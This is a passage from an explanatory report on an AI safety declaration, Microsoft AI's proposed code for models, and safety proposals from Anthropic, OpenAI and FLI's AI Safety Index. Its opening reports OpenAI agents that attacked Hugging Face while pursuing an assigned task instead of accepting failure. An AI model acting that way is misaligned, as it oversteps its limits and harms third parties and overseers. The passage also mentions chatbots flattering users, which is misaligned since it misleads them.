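The third rule is more useful than anything comparable in the declaration. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete an assignment, and a model that reliably accepted failure would have stopped. The declaration's general demand for human control covers such behaviour but doesn't specify what engineers should train a model to do.

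A code for models also suits the seven principles that place a duty on the AI system, because a developer can train a chatbot, for example, not to flatter its users. Training is imperfect, so Microsoft would still need a working off-switch for any model that violated the code.

Microsoft and the declaration conflict in the last row. Under Independent Oversight, the signers reject industry self-regulation, and a company that writes its own rules can also rewrite them. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that laboratories should coordinate by disclosing their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties". Disclosure would let outsiders warn the public about a dangerous model, but they could not stop Microsoft from building it.

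It is unclear whether the declaration influenced the code. Suleyman signed the declaration and unveiled the code, which suggests a link, but he may have signed after Microsoft drafted the code. He had also called his approach "humanist" since 2025, before the coalition ratified its text, so it is just as likely that he signed because he already held these views. In any case, Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

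### The other laboratories

None of the other leading AI companies appears to have adopted the declaration or responded to it publicly. A few employees of Google, Google DeepMind and Meta have signed, but they cannot commit their employers to it.

Anthropic and OpenAI proposed safety measures in the days before FLI's assembly. Herrera links these proposals to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic to verify its safety practices and report incidents. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman said a collaboration between laboratories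 was coming soon.

The evaluators Amodei offered would have more access than the declaration requires, but they could only inspect a system and report on it, whereas the signers want overseers who can prohibit one. Suleyman pointed out that the industry had discussed such evaluators for years without settling who would count as neutral, what they would do inside a company or when they would start. AI executives have said that a joint slowdown might need the government's consent, because competitors who agree to limit their products can break antitrust law. Trump dismissed their concerns that weekend and called doomsday scenarios exaggerated.

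FLI presses the companies more directly through its AI Safety Index, which grades nine of them in six areas. Five leading companies took part in the index's survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. They were responding to FLI but not to the declaration, which it published three months later.
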